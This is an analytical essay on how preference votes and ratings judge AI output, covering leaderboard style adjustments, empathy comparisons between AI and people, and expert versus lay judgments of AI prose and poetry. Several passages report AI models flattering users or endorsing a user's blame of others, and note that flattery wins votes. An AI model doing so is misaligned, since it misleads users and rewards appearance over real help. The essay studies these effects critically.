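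The drop in the sycophancy figure from 1.33 to 1.12 after adjustment suggests that the more flattering models also tended to have other strengths. Prolific's explanation, that some weak models happen to be sycophantic, is less convincing. Weak models lose more often, so failing to adjust for their weakness should make flattery look less rewarding than it is. The adjusted figure is still the better estimate of the effect of flattery itself.

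### Who decides what counts as pollution

Prolific then ranked the models again, with the effects of sycophancy, length and unfounded confidence removed, and called the result a taste board. It correlated at 0.99 with the ordinary ranking. The top four models kept their places, but Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from fifth to tenth.

The 0.99 does not show that ordinary votes measure quality almost perfectly. Both rankings use largely the same votes, and a ranking only compares models with each other. If every model flattered its users equally, removing the effect of flattery would leave the order unchanged, however many votes flattery had won. Prolific itself warns that all models could become more flattering together without any change in the ranking.

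The taste board also depends on Prolific's choice of what to remove. Prolific treats sycophancy as pollution because it wins votes but has almost no correlation with substance (0.04), and because its effect remains after adjusting for substance. Yet "genuine engagement" and attention to the user's situation also win votes after adjusting for substance, with odds ratios of 1.23 and 1.17, and Prolific takes this as evidence that they add to quality. Engagement overlaps more with substance than sycophancy does, but that matters only if achieving the user's goal is the right standard, and Prolific chose that standard before looking at the rest.

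This choice is reasonable for a request to fix a spreadsheet, but harder to apply to the woman whose father died, who may have no goal beyond telling someone. If the AI assures her that everything she feels is valid, a model judge could score that as engagement, sycophancy or achieving the goal. The taste board would reward the assurance in two of those cases and discount it in the other.

The judge may also be biased, because language models that score answers can favour some features of style more strongly than people do. Any such bias would affect the substance score that Prolific uses to identify pollution. Prolific says it chose features other than the ones participants rated, to avoid circularity. That helps, but it doesn't ensure that the judge scores substance correctly.

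Like Surge AI, Prolific has a commercial interest in its result, since it sells access to the kind of people whose judgment it praises. An independent replication in which people judge substance would be stronger evidence than either company's findings.

### Varying style on purpose

All the regressions above use answers as the models wrote them. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials in which researchers would vary the style themselves. If researchers add headings to answers chosen at random, a higher win rate for those answers can't be explained by better models using more headings.

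Some features are easy to vary while holding the content fixed. A tester could pick one of two condolences at random and delay it by five seconds without changing a word. If the delayed reply won more often, the loading-time effect Scale AI found would be a confound for anyone trying to judge the text. Bold type is almost as easy to vary, because the same words can appear with or without it.

Length is harder, but an experiment could still provide some evidence about *k*. Researchers could write two longer versions of the person's short condolence, both with the same number of words. One would repeat the sympathy in different phrases, and the other would ask about the woman's father. If both gain the same number of votes, raters are probably rewarding length as such. If only the version with the question gains, length matters because of the content of the extra words, and subtracting its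 effect would be a mistake. Unlike pasting the same text three times, this would test the kind of padding that people actually write.

Even a clear result would not refute the constituent account. If the padded version won by 0.25, the experiment would show that the extra words caused the difference in votes, which a regression cannot show. It would not settle whether that difference is the size of the bias, as a defender of the confound view would say, or the value of the kindness, as someone who thinks that writing at length is part of kindness would say.

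For tone, it isn't clear what holding the content fixed would mean. "You keep reaching for the phone because you loved talking to him" is warmer than "Reaching for the phone is a common response to grief", but its content also differs, because it is about the grieving person rather than people in general. A tester who treats these sentences as the same content in two styles has already decided that the difference between them isn't part of empathy.

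## What raters of empathy can and cannot detect

Suppose raters score the AI's condolence at 4.2 out of 5 for empathy and the person's at 3.5. The gap could have four explanations. The AI may have felt more for the woman than the person did, which hardly anyone believes. It may have understood her better, recognizing that she reaches for the phone because she misses her father, not because she has forgotten he is dead. Its reply may have made her feel more heard. Or the reply may only have looked more empathic to the strangers who scored it.

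Each of these can occur without the others. A friend in tears may write a clumsy condolence card, and a professional card writer may judge the mourner's mood accurately without feeling anything. Psychologists have used the word "empathy" for most of them. "Everybody comes up with a definition, but nobody agrees," the psychologist Mark Davis says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. He and his co-authors warn of the "jingle fallacy", the assumption that two things are the same because they share a name.

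Anyone can report an impression of a reply, but only the person who received it can report whether they felt heard. To measure understanding, a tester would need to record that person's feelings before showing them any replies, then check each reply against the record. Rating a text can't measure what its writer felt, because someone could write the same words without meaning them. Most published comparisons of people and AI have measured onlookers' impressions, and in a smaller number, recipients were asked whether they felt heard.

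### Who did the rating

The best-known comparison is from 2023 and is now mainly of historical interest. Ayers and colleagues had ChatGPT answer 195 medical questions that physicians had already answered on a Reddit forum. Health professionals preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of 585 evaluations and found its answers more empathic. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, note that three clinicians rated the answers, rather than the patients who had asked the questions.

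Studies continued to use that arrangement after the chatbot was replaced. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* summarises a later systematic review of 15 comparisons, whose pooled results also favoured AI. Most of the assessments covered text alone, many used stand-ins for patients, and they relied heavily on unvalidated measures.

*HEART* (2026) used newer models and longer conversations, but its raters were still onlookers. They read an exchange between a distressed person and a supporter, then picked the better final message without knowing who had written it. When comparing a model's message with a person's, they chose the model's 46.8% of the time and the person's 35.8%, and called the rest ties. Excluding ties, they chose the model's message about 57% of the time.

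The result also depends on which human writers the models are compared with. On HEART's rating scale, GPT-5 scored about 102 points above the best human writer, who scored about 167 points above the replies in the original conversations. If these are ordinary Elo points, GPT-5 would beat the best human writer 64% of the time, and that writer would beat the original replies 72% of the time.

Some researchers have asked recipients to rate the replies. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, describe an earlier experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak in which participants wrote about a difficult situation in their own lives and rated the reply they got. AI replies scored higher than human ones for accuracy and for making participants feel heard. Of these comparisons, this one came closest to measuring understanding, since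 people know a good deal about their own feelings. But a participant might also call a reply accurate because it gave a flattering account of them.

Recipients notice things that onlookers can't. In *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025), 109 office workers rated the empathy of AI models in their own conversations, reply by reply. A single poor reply could pull down a participant's rating of the whole conversation. When participants explained their ratings, they often cited expectations they had never typed, which a stranger reading the transcript could not have known about.

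### The same words under two names

Researchers have tested whether raters can detect a writer's feelings from the text by showing them the same texts under true and false labels naming the writer. If raters could, the labels would have little effect on their ratings.

Ruben and colleagues asked 1,454 lay readers to imagine being the patient and rate one answer each from 65 of the 2023 question-and-answer pairs. The chatbot's answers averaged 3.65 for empathy when readers thought a physician had written them and 3.30 when they thought a chatbot had. The physicians' answers averaged 2.58 and 2.33. Answers therefore scored about 0.3 points higher under the physician label, and the chatbot's answers scored about 1.0 point higher than the physicians' under either label. Coders who didn't know who had written the answers found the physicians' much more hurried, which is unsurprising because the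 physicians were answering strangers unpaid.

*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) had raters judge three kinds of empathy separately. Its 100 texts, half written by people and half by GPT-4, advised a friend facing a break-up. Raters judged on a five-point scale whether the author seemed to detect the friend's emotional state (cognitive empathy), to experience similar emotions or situations (emotional empathy), and to be motivated to engage empathetically (motivational empathy). They also said whether they would be satisfied with the advice. The table gives the averages from the second of two experiments, with 500 participants.

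| Rating | Person's text, labelled human | Person's text, labelled AI | AI's text, labelled human | AI's text, labelled AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 3.67 | 3.28 | 4.13 | 3.95 |
| Cognitive empathy | 3.65 | 3.37 | 4.22 | 4.13 |
| Emotional empathy | 3.44 | 3.12 | 3.39 | 3.05 |
| Motivational empathy | 4.04 | 3.83 | 4.37 | 4.19 |

The text made a large difference to ratings of cognitive empathy, while the label had no effect that met the researchers' strict threshold. The AI label lowered emotional empathy scores by about a third of a point, whoever had written the advice, and the real author made no detectable difference. Raters seem to have judged understanding from the words and shared feeling from what they had been told about the author. Even so, texts with the AI label scored slightly above the midpoint of 3 for seeming to come from someone who had felt or been through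 something similar.

The human writers were advising an imaginary friend and may have felt very little, so the result doesn't prove that raters missed real feelings in their texts. The experiment may also understate how much ordinary AI writing differs from human writing, because GPT-4 had instructions to sound human and raters saw only the 50 texts from each source that earlier readers had found most human.

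In the first experiment, with 641 participants, the label had no reliable effect on any of the ratings. The researchers excluded nearly a third of the original participants because they couldn't recall the label afterwards. For the second experiment, they repeated the label on every page, alongside a picture of a person or a robot. Studies of recipients have found a more consistent effect. Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025) describes nine experiments by Rubin and colleagues with more than 6,000 people, who found AI replies more supportive and caring when they believed a person had written them. A label may matter more to people who have just confided in the person or AI it describes.

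Festor and colleagues also worked out how much of the variation in scores came from the raters and how much from the texts. For emotional empathy in the second experiment, raters accounted for 31.0% and texts for 10.9%. Raters accounted for more of the variation than texts did on all four questions in both experiments, so knowing who gave a score would help you predict it more than knowing which text was scored.

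This is less of a problem for preference comparisons than it sounds. Part of the 31.0% probably comes from generous raters who give high marks to everything, and they have no reason to favour either reply when comparing two. The remaining 58% is more troublesome because it mixes carelessness with particular people's reactions to particular texts. Averaging reduces both. Each text had about 25 ratings, and by the reliability formula used earlier for patients' scores of their doctors, their average has a reliability of about 0.75. A tester can therefore learn fairly well how a text strikes people in general, though one person's score reveals little about the text.

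### Rated higher, chosen less

Raters in most experiments have to read whatever the researchers give them, but Wenger and colleagues let them choose the source. (Two of the three researchers, Cameron and Inzlicht, had earlier written in praise of empathic AI.) Participants imagined a series of situations, such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died in his sleep. Each time, they took a reply from one of two accurately labeled decks, "HUMAN" or "AI".

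In three studies, participants chose the human deck 57.1%, 57.8% and 62.1% of the time but rated the AI's replies higher. On a seven-point scale, the AI's lead was 0.89 in the first study, on a mix of questions about empathy and comfort, and 0.84 in the second, on feeling heard. It fell to 0.21 in the third, where the human replies were the selected ones from Ovsyannikova and colleagues' experiments, including some by crisis-line responders. *Do people want empathy from AI?*, the researchers' own summary, reports the same split between choices and ratings in a fourth study, which used situations from participants' own lives.

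Rubin and colleagues offered participants an immediate AI reply or a later human one, and The Jerusalem Post's *Study* reports that participants were willing to wait days for the human reply.

A common explanation for choosing human empathy is that a person gives up time to offer it and a chatbot doesn't. But Wenger and colleagues' participants thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the people had, by about 0.8 points on a five-point scale in the second study. Replies that seemed to take more effort also got higher empathy scores, whether they came from the AI or a person, though the link was stronger for human replies. Perhaps people judge effort by a text's length and polish even when they know a machine produced it in seconds. If so, the time a person gives up can explain the choices only if people think about it when choosing who should reply but forget it when reading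 the replies.

The choices and the scores are compatible. Participants chose a deck before they saw the reply, based on whom they wanted to hear from, so they could prefer one source and still score the other's replies higher. They also scored only replies from the deck they had chosen. If they picked the AI when they wanted something tidy and the human when they wanted company, the two sets of scores reflect different wants.

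The split between scores and choices is still a problem for the construct view, because its defenders have to say which of the two is the quality. If it is the score, AI can be better at empathy even though people would rather have a person's, and if it is the choice, most published comparisons measured the wrong thing. Harsanyi's idea that people want actual understanding, and not only the feeling of it, fits the choices better than prejudice does. A defender of the confound view could blame prejudice, since participants who expected cold replies from the AI were mistaken, but they had 16 or 20 turns to find that out.

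*Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a philosophical reply to Anat Perry, one of Rubin's co-authors, argues that the value of empathy doesn't depend only on the recipient's attitude to the person who offers it. A parent's empathy, for example, is good for a child whether or not the child believes in it. If this is right, a preference for human replies wouldn't show that AI empathy is worthless, nor would high scores show that it is worth much.

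### Soothe, reframe or endorse

Suppose the woman adds that her brother hasn't called since their father died, and says it's because he never cared about their father. One reply might soothe her ("Of course that hurts"), another might reframe what happened ("Some people go quiet when they grieve"), and a third might endorse her account ("He obviously never cared"). All three can sound equally warm, but the third could help end her relationship with her brother.

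Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) developed a way to measure this difference in *What Users Cannot See*. They worked with a clinical psychologist to define nine behaviours, three each for Soothe (comfort and calming), Reframe (offering another way to see the situation) and Endorse (agreeing with the user's view of causes or blame). They then had GPT-5.6 Luna answer 2,991 Reddit posts from people venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post three times, once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist.

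Two other models marked the replies for the nine behaviours. Endorse was almost uncorrelated with Soothe and Reframe, so the comfort in a reply barely predicts whether it also endorses. The table shows how much the friend and therapist replies differed from the default, in standard deviations. It then gives lay people's helpfulness scores for a smaller sample.

| Measure | Default | Friend | Therapist |
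|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 0 | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframe | 0 | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorse | 0 | +0.21 | −0.10 |
| Helpfulness, from 0 to 4 | 2.73 | 2.87 | 2.78 |

The helpfulness scores came from 94 American adults. Each read one post and its three replies, without knowing that a model had written the replies, and marked which of the nine behaviours each reply contained. Two annotators from a university counselling programme separately marked 60 of the 90 replies. Both annotators found one of the Endorse behaviours in 30 instances, and the majority of lay raters found it in 18 of those (60%).

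When both experts saw no endorsement, they correctly reported none in 86% of cases. They were more prone to over-reporting comfort, catching 86% of it but also reporting it in 41% of the cases where both experts saw none. These raters had a list of behaviours to look for, which voters in an ordinary preference comparison don't have.

This is the best evidence so far that people can like a supportive reply without noticing what it does, but it is weaker than the paper's title suggests. With only 30 instances, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. Lay raters caught 67% of the Reframe behaviours, so endorsement may not be unusually hard to detect. The raters were also strangers reading other people's posts rather than the users themselves.

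The experts had trouble with Endorse too. Chi and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The two experts reached 0.80 on Soothe and 0.69 on Reframe but only 0.40 on Endorse. The lay raters' average agreed with the experts' average about as well, at 0.41, but averages are steadier than single judgments, so the comparison favours the lay raters. The scoring guide may partly explain the low agreement. Raters mark whether an Endorse behaviour is present and then rate its severity from 1 to 4, but for two of the three behaviours a severity of 1 means that the behaviour is absent.

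The friend and therapist replies differed in Endorse by only about 0.3 standard deviations, so raters might have given them nearly equal helpfulness scores even if they had noticed every instance. Chi and colleagues compare the averages for the three roles, but a stronger test would compare the helpfulness of replies that endorse with that of replies that don't.

Endorsement doesn't always count against a reply, either. The woman's brother may never have cared, and Chi and colleagues accept that agreeing with someone who has suffered an injustice can be right. They didn't follow anyone afterwards, so they can't say whether endorsement made people angrier or worse off. On the confound view, the raters missed something that should lower the score. Someone who holds the construct view can argue that the woman asked for comfort and got it, and that advice about her brother would need a separate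 test. That argument is reasonable for a score labelled "comfort" but much less so for one labelled "helpfulness".

### What experts, crowds and models agree on

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared how communication experts, crowd workers and language models judged 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The judges answered up to nine questions about each conversation, drawn from four questionnaires, some existing and some new, with 21 questions in all.

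The median kappa was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between the experts and the model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd. (Kumar and colleagues give 0.20 for the crowd in their discussion, but the median of the 21 published values is 0.33.) The crowd also gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions.

Even the experts' agreement depended on what they were judging. They agreed well on visible behaviour, such as whether the supporter gave practical advice (0.77) or asked about the other person's experiences (0.76), but their median agreement was 0.29 on whether a reply communicated an understanding of those experiences. So what many people would call the core of empathy is among the hardest qualities to judge from a transcript, even for experts.

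If the crowd workers made mistakes, they did so by judging supporters too generously. In one conversation the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". Experts called this dismissive because it treated one person's trouble as everybody's. One crowd worker agreed with them, another thought it validated the person's emotions, and a third thought it showed understanding. Kumar and colleagues suspect that crowd workers reward good intentions.

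But where recipients had rated the replies themselves, crowd workers agreed with them more than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suggest that recipients and crowd workers may both tend to give high marks. That could explain part of the result, since kappa is higher when scores match, and two generous judges will match more often. Another possible explanation is that experts are good at detecting the behaviours in their questionnaires, but those behaviours are only loosely related to feeling heard.

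### Warmth in place of an answer

Lay raters do better with a more concrete question. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) gives the example of someone who has just lost a job, has two months of savings and asks what to do first. A reply that says "You're not alone" but never mentions unemployment benefits is kind but nearly useless. To detect such replies, raters mentally delete every purely supportive sentence and ask whether a complete answer remains. If what remains is noticeably thin or almost empty, Ariel and Laban call the reply displaced, meaning comfort has replaced help.

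Two raters recruited online applied this test to 191 replies. Their kappa for how badly comfort had displaced help was 0.79 with each other and 0.82 with Ariel and Laban's own scores. By contrast, Chi and colleagues' lay raters barely agreed with each other about endorsement. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Ariel and Laban's raters had a detailed guide and far more practice. Still, the results show that people without professional training can learn not to be swayed by a warm tone when they know what to look for.

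Public voters don't seem to reward displacement overall. Among 15 models with Arena ratings, those with higher ratings displaced help less (rank correlation −0.71). This is some evidence that voters approve more of models that help more, but more capable models tend to do better at most things, so the correlation doesn't show that voters noticed the missing advice. GPT-4o, an older model with a strong Arena rating, displaced help in 17% of the cases designed to provoke displacement.

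Displacement is also distinct from flattery. In 80 replies to complex requests, two human raters found 28 that flattered or deferred to the user and six that displaced help. Only three did both. A reply can flatter without displacing help, for example by praising a bad plan but still listing the steps and the obstacle.

The condolence would fail the deletion test, since a good one may contain only supportive sentences. Ariel and Laban therefore reverse the standard for 35 scenarios in which someone is distressed and has no practical problem to solve. In these scenarios, a response should offer comfort, and it fails if it gives unrequested advice. Mistral 7B, a small model, failed this way 42% of the time. Raters can apply either standard only if they know what the person wanted. Ariel and Laban decided that themselves when they wrote the scenarios, but the bereaved woman wrote only that she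 keeps picking up the phone, without saying what she wanted.

### A crowd or a placebo

The psychologist Mark Thornton doubts that AI's wins show any special gift for empathy. In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, Thornton (2026) compares them to the wisdom of the crowd. In 1906, the statistician Francis Galton collected hundreds of guesses at the weight of an ox at a livestock fair. Most guesses were far off, but the errors cancelled out and the average was very close. A language model has learned from many people consoling each other, and Thornton thinks its replies similarly avoid the mistakes any one of them would make. In his interview with the Association for Psychological Science, he calls the result "a synthesis of human empathy".

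The analogy explains how AI could win without understanding anybody. It leaves out preference training, which pushes a model beyond the average of what people write and towards what raters choose. Also, anyone can check an ox's weight, but a condolence can be judged only by its readers' reactions and whatever definition of empathy the tester adopts. On the confound view, averaging may remove the awkward question about the woman's father along with the tactless remark, and raters who never knew him won't notice it's gone. On the construct view, a reply without the usual blunders is better, however it was produced. A tester could check part of Thornton's explanation by merging ten people's condolences into one. If the merged version beat the individual ones as often as an AI's does, averaging alone could explain the AI's wins.

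Thornton also compares empathic AI to a placebo, an inert treatment that can make patients feel better because they believe in it, and suggests that even clear benefits may not justify using AI for empathy. Proponents of the construct view can answer that the pain relief from a placebo is real, and that comfort is more like pain relief than like curing an infection. Proponents of the confound view will point out that patients' reports of relief can't show whether they took a drug or a sugar pill, just as empathy ratings can't show whether a response reflects understanding or a good imitation of it.

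On the conditional view, the question is whether the comfort lasts once people know its source. For onlookers most of it seems to, since AI advice still scored higher than human advice for overall quality in Festor and colleagues' second experiment when both were honestly labelled.

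## Whose approval counts: experts, general readers and individual users

The recipient's reaction to a condolence has some claim to count for more than a stranger's, but a poem or short story usually has no particular recipient. No outside fact settles whether it is good either, so literature should suit the construct view, on which readers' preference for one story may be enough to make it better. But trained readers and general readers sometimes prefer different texts, and proponents of the construct view then have to explain how each text can be better than the other.

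### Poems for people who seldom read poems

In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked people to rate poems by ten established poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, alongside imitations by ChatGPT-3.5, a model now long obsolete. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, reanalysed the ratings of the 230 participants who were told nothing about authorship. On a seven-point scale, the AI's poems averaged 5.30 and the poets' 4.18.

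Mistakes about authorship explain very little of that lead. These readers attributed 61% of the AI's poems and 55% of the real poets' poems to a person, and they rated poems 0.89 points higher when they thought a person had written them. Even if that belief caused the whole 0.89-point difference, the six-percentage-point gap would account for only about 0.05 of the AI's 1.12-point lead.

About 90% of Porter and Machery's participants read poetry a few times a year or less, as the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024) notes in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*. Porter and Machery think participants preferred the AI's poems because they were easier to understand.

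Davis found almost no original thoughts, metaphors or phrases in the AI's poems. Of the 49 poems that did not merely quote Chaucer, 47 had a regular alternating metre and 42 used four-line stanzas, usually with simple rhymes. People enjoy such features in their own right. In *Aesthetic and Emotional Effects of Meter and Rhyme in Poetry*, non-expert listeners liked stanzas of older German verse more when the stanzas rhymed and had a regular metre. Replacing the words with made-up ones did not change how much they liked the stanzas, but it weakened the emotional effect.

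Davis considers it "close to being an objective truth" that a real Whitman poem is better than the AI's imitation, but adds that preferring the imitation "may be perfectly reasonable". If both claims are true, someone can reasonably prefer the worse poem, which a defender of the construct view would find hard to accept. However, Davis is one reader, and he knew which poems came from the AI.

### Prose before and after fine-tuning

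In a larger experiment, trained and general readers judged the same texts without being told who had written them. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. The writers imitated 50 acclaimed authors in passages of up to 450 words, using 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a summary of the required content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged pairs of human and AI passages, with no writer judging their own work.

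For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on each author's complete books. These models were trained on far more of each author's work than the 20 excerpts the human writers had.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. They divide the odds that readers choose the AI's passage by the odds that they choose the person's, so if *p* is the AI's win rate,

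odds ratio = (*p* / (1 − *p*))².

When trained writers judged quality, the ratio was 0.13 before fine-tuning, which corresponds to an AI win rate of about 27%. They therefore preferred human prose by a bit under three to one, not by nearly eight to one as the ratio might suggest. The table converts the ratios for the prompted models to win rates and gives the published win rates for the fine-tuned models, which fit the same formula.

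| AI's passage | Question | Trained writers choosing AI | General readers choosing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Which is better written? | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned | Which is better written? | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned | Which is closer to the author's style? | 74% | 80% |

Before fine-tuning, the two groups disagreed about which passages were better written. Afterwards, both favoured the AI's, though the trained writers' 58% could be anywhere from 52% to 63%. Anyone who trusted these experts when they chose human prose has to take their later preference for the AI's seriously too.

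A follow-up, Chakrabarty and Dhillon's *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), reports that experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning. It seems to use the same experts and passages, so it isn't an independent replication. The figure is higher because it counts the majority verdict of three experts on each pair. If three judges each had an independent 73% chance of choosing the human passage, the majority would choose it about 82% of the time.

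### Three explanations for the split

Experts may see merit that other people miss. Chakrabarty and Dhillon quote a general reader who complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist famous for long sentences. General readers mostly explained their choices by how well a passage flowed or how easy it was to follow. The trained writers quoted particular lines more often, and two of them independently picked out the same image of a blue, tulip-shaped pot. *Reading Russian poetry*, an eye-tracking study, found that novices sped up as they read a poem while poets kept a steady pace, so poets may notice more. But people who have spent years in writing workshops have also practiced justifying their opinions, so their fuller explanations may not come from better judgment.

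Alternatively, experts may just have different tastes. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl, who describes how American writing programmes moved from teaching "show, don't tell" in the 1940s to "find your voice" in the 1960s and 1970s. If standards change that much within a generation, experts' judgments may partly reflect what they were taught to value.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, analyzed 101 people's judgments of 1,471 stories from five earlier studies. For each person, they trained a model to predict preferences from 17 measurable features of the text. The readers fell into two groups. The mostly lay group gave more weight to readability and sentence structure, while the mostly expert group gave more weight to rhythm, changes of mood and the mix of themes.

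The groups read different texts, which weakens this evidence that experts and lay readers have different tastes. One set of lay readers judged film synopses by ordinary writers and a small AI model, while one set of experts compared AI stories with fiction from *The New Yorker*. If the *New Yorker* stories happened to vary more in mood, variation in mood would help predict the experts' choices even if they liked those stories for some other reason.

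Each group may also be right about what is good for it. A difficult poem may reward an afternoon's study, but that doesn't help someone who will read it for only two minutes. On this account, neither group is mistaken, because "better" means "better for readers like us". This is a stronger claim than saying that the groups have different tastes, since one taste could still be superior to the other.

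### Agreement among readers who don't know the author

If experts see something real, they should agree with one another without knowing who wrote the text. In the 1920s, the critic I. A. Richards gave about 100 literature students 13 poems without the poets' names, and concluded that each student had reached a different verdict. Davis quotes George Orwell's account, in which the students were cool towards a John Donne sonnet that Orwell thought magnificent and praised an Alfred Noyes poem that he considered bombast. But Richards did no statistics, and *On Elementary Affective Decisions* describes a later reanalysis, together with two new studies of the same poems, that found significant agreement on 37 of 40 scales. Significant agreement can still be weak, and it doesn't mean that the students agreed with Orwell.

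Chakrabarty and colleagues' trained writers agreed with each other fairly well on quality, with a kappa of 0.41 for the prompted passages and 0.67 for the fine-tuned ones. General readers' kappas were 0.08 and 0.12. If we treat kappa as the reliability of one vote and apply the formula used earlier for patients' ratings, one trained writer's vote on a prompted pair measures trained writers' opinion about as well as eight general readers' votes measure general readers' opinion.

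The trained writers could also have agreed because they shared a suspicion of AI. Detection software flagged 97% of the prompted passages, and the more confidently it flagged a passage, the less likely the trained writers were to choose it. They may have recognised AI prose and marked it down, or they may have disliked the same clichés that the software detected. But after the AI was fine-tuned, the software flagged only 3% of its passages, and the trained writers agreed with one another even more about quality. Suspicion of AI is therefore unlikely to explain their agreement. Their agreement still doesn't show that their standard is right, because people with similar training could easily share a taste.

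Training may not help readers recognise AI poetry. The 50 humanities students and graduates in *Creating a digital poet* (2026) attributed 54% of human poems and 52% of AI poems to people. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) found no sign that a background in poetry helped Czech readers tell the difference. Both studies tested whether readers could identify authorship rather than how they judged quality, but the results suggest that experts could judge AI poems without knowing that AI wrote them.

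### Reading again

If general readers are missing something, a second reading should bring their preferences closer to the experts'. But people also tend to like things more just because they have seen them before. Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) discuss this effect in *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* and tested it with landscapes by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais and by Thomas Kinkade, a popular American artist whom critics despise. The University of Leeds's *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?* reports that repeated viewing made people like Millais's paintings more and Kinkade's less. Familiarity alone should have made people like both painters' work more, so the result supports the idea that people can come to see quality, or the lack of it, though two painters are a narrow basis for a general rule.

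The evidence for prose is less clear. Earlier research had found that readers appreciated literary stories more on a second reading, but not versions stripped of their literary features. *Understanding and Appreciating Literary Texts Through Rereading* (Hakemulder and Kuijpers, 2018) reports three experiments on why. Appreciation grew mostly when readers felt they understood the text better, regardless of how literary it was. A difficult passage might therefore gain votes on a second reading because readers find it less confusing rather than because they notice its artistry.

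Longer texts may also give readers time to notice more. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), keen readers of fiction compared human and AI translations of 8,000-word excerpts from books. They had trouble telling which translation was by AI but still preferred the human ones, and the AI translations varied more in quality within a book. Readers have little chance to notice such unevenness in a 450-word passage. But these readers were also more practised than most, so length may not explain their preference.

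A direct test would be to have general readers judge Chakrabarty and colleagues' prompted pairs again a week later. If the AI's share of their choices fell from 57% towards the 27% it got from trained writers, that would suggest the general readers had missed something the first time. If it stayed at 57%, a difference in taste would become a more likely explanation.

The results of training general readers would be harder to interpret, because a course might teach people to notice clichés or just to share the teacher's dislike of them. Researchers could instead tell readers that a phrase appears in thousands of other stories, without saying whether that is bad. If readers then changed their votes, the experts would be objecting to something general readers also care about.

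Experts also had second thoughts when Chakrabarty and Dhillon told 21 of the writers that they had sometimes preferred AI prose. One worried about having been "looking primarily for just readability". Some began to value writing for its process and intention rather than its aesthetic quality. The news may have made them reflect more carefully, or they may have been looking for a standard that AI couldn't meet. Either way, a reader who judges intention is no longer judging which passage is better written.

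### A tie that describes nobody

Suppose half of the hundred raters think a condolence should reassure, and half think it should ask about the woman's father. The AI's reassuring reply wins 90% of the first group's votes and 10% of the second's. Its overall win rate is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

The Bradley-Terry formula gives the two replies equal scores, although hardly any of the raters think they are equally good. On the log-odds scale, the AI's lead is 2.2 among raters who want reassurance and −2.2 among the rest. If *w* is the share of raters who want reassurance, the AI's win rate is 0.1 + 0.8*w*, which reaches 60% when *w* is 0.625. A tester could therefore turn a tie into a win by recruiting a larger share of raters who want reassurance, without changing either reply or any rater's preferences.

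Something similar could happen with Chakrabarty and colleagues' data, in which three trained writers and 19 general readers judged the quality of each prompted pair. Pooling their votes would give the AI about 53%, even though the trained writers clearly preferred the human prose. The result would have been a tie if trained writers had cast just under a quarter of the votes.

Pooled results can also hide disagreement among people who have similar expertise or answer the same question. In *Can ChatGPT write better scientific titles?*, AI-written titles for medical papers won 61.8% of 1,049 comparisons, but five of the 21 raters preferred the human ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI-written passages. We can't tell from that figure alone whether most readers were nearly indifferent or large groups had strong and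 opposite preferences.

### Rankings for individual users

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) goes further by ranking the models separately for each user. It takes the 115 people who had voted at least 25 times in a public set of Chatbot Arena votes, and compares each person's ranking with the pooled one. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings had the same order, and 0 that they were unrelated. With the Bradley-Terry formula, the average correlation was 0.04, and 57% of users were below 0.1. With Elo ratings, which are updated after each vote, the average was 0.43.

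Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the pooled leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model. That may be true for some users, but much of the disagreement could be noise. The 20 models form 190 possible pairs, and the average user sent 59 different requests, or about one comparison for every three pairs. A model that happened to win its only two comparisons could rank near the top for that user.

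The gap between 0.04 and 0.43 also suggests noise, because both methods used the same votes. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley-Terry captures individual preferences that Elo averages away. But Elo changes a model's rating by a limited amount after each vote, whereas Bradley-Terry can give extreme scores when there are few votes, so Bradley-Terry may just be more sensitive to chance.

They test whether the average correlation differs from zero, but it would be more useful to compare it with the average for simulated users who all share the pooled preferences and cast as few votes as the real users. If the simulated users' rankings differed just as much from the pooled one, the low correlation would not be evidence of individual taste. Another check would be to split each real user's votes in half and see whether one half predicted the other better than the pooled ranking did.

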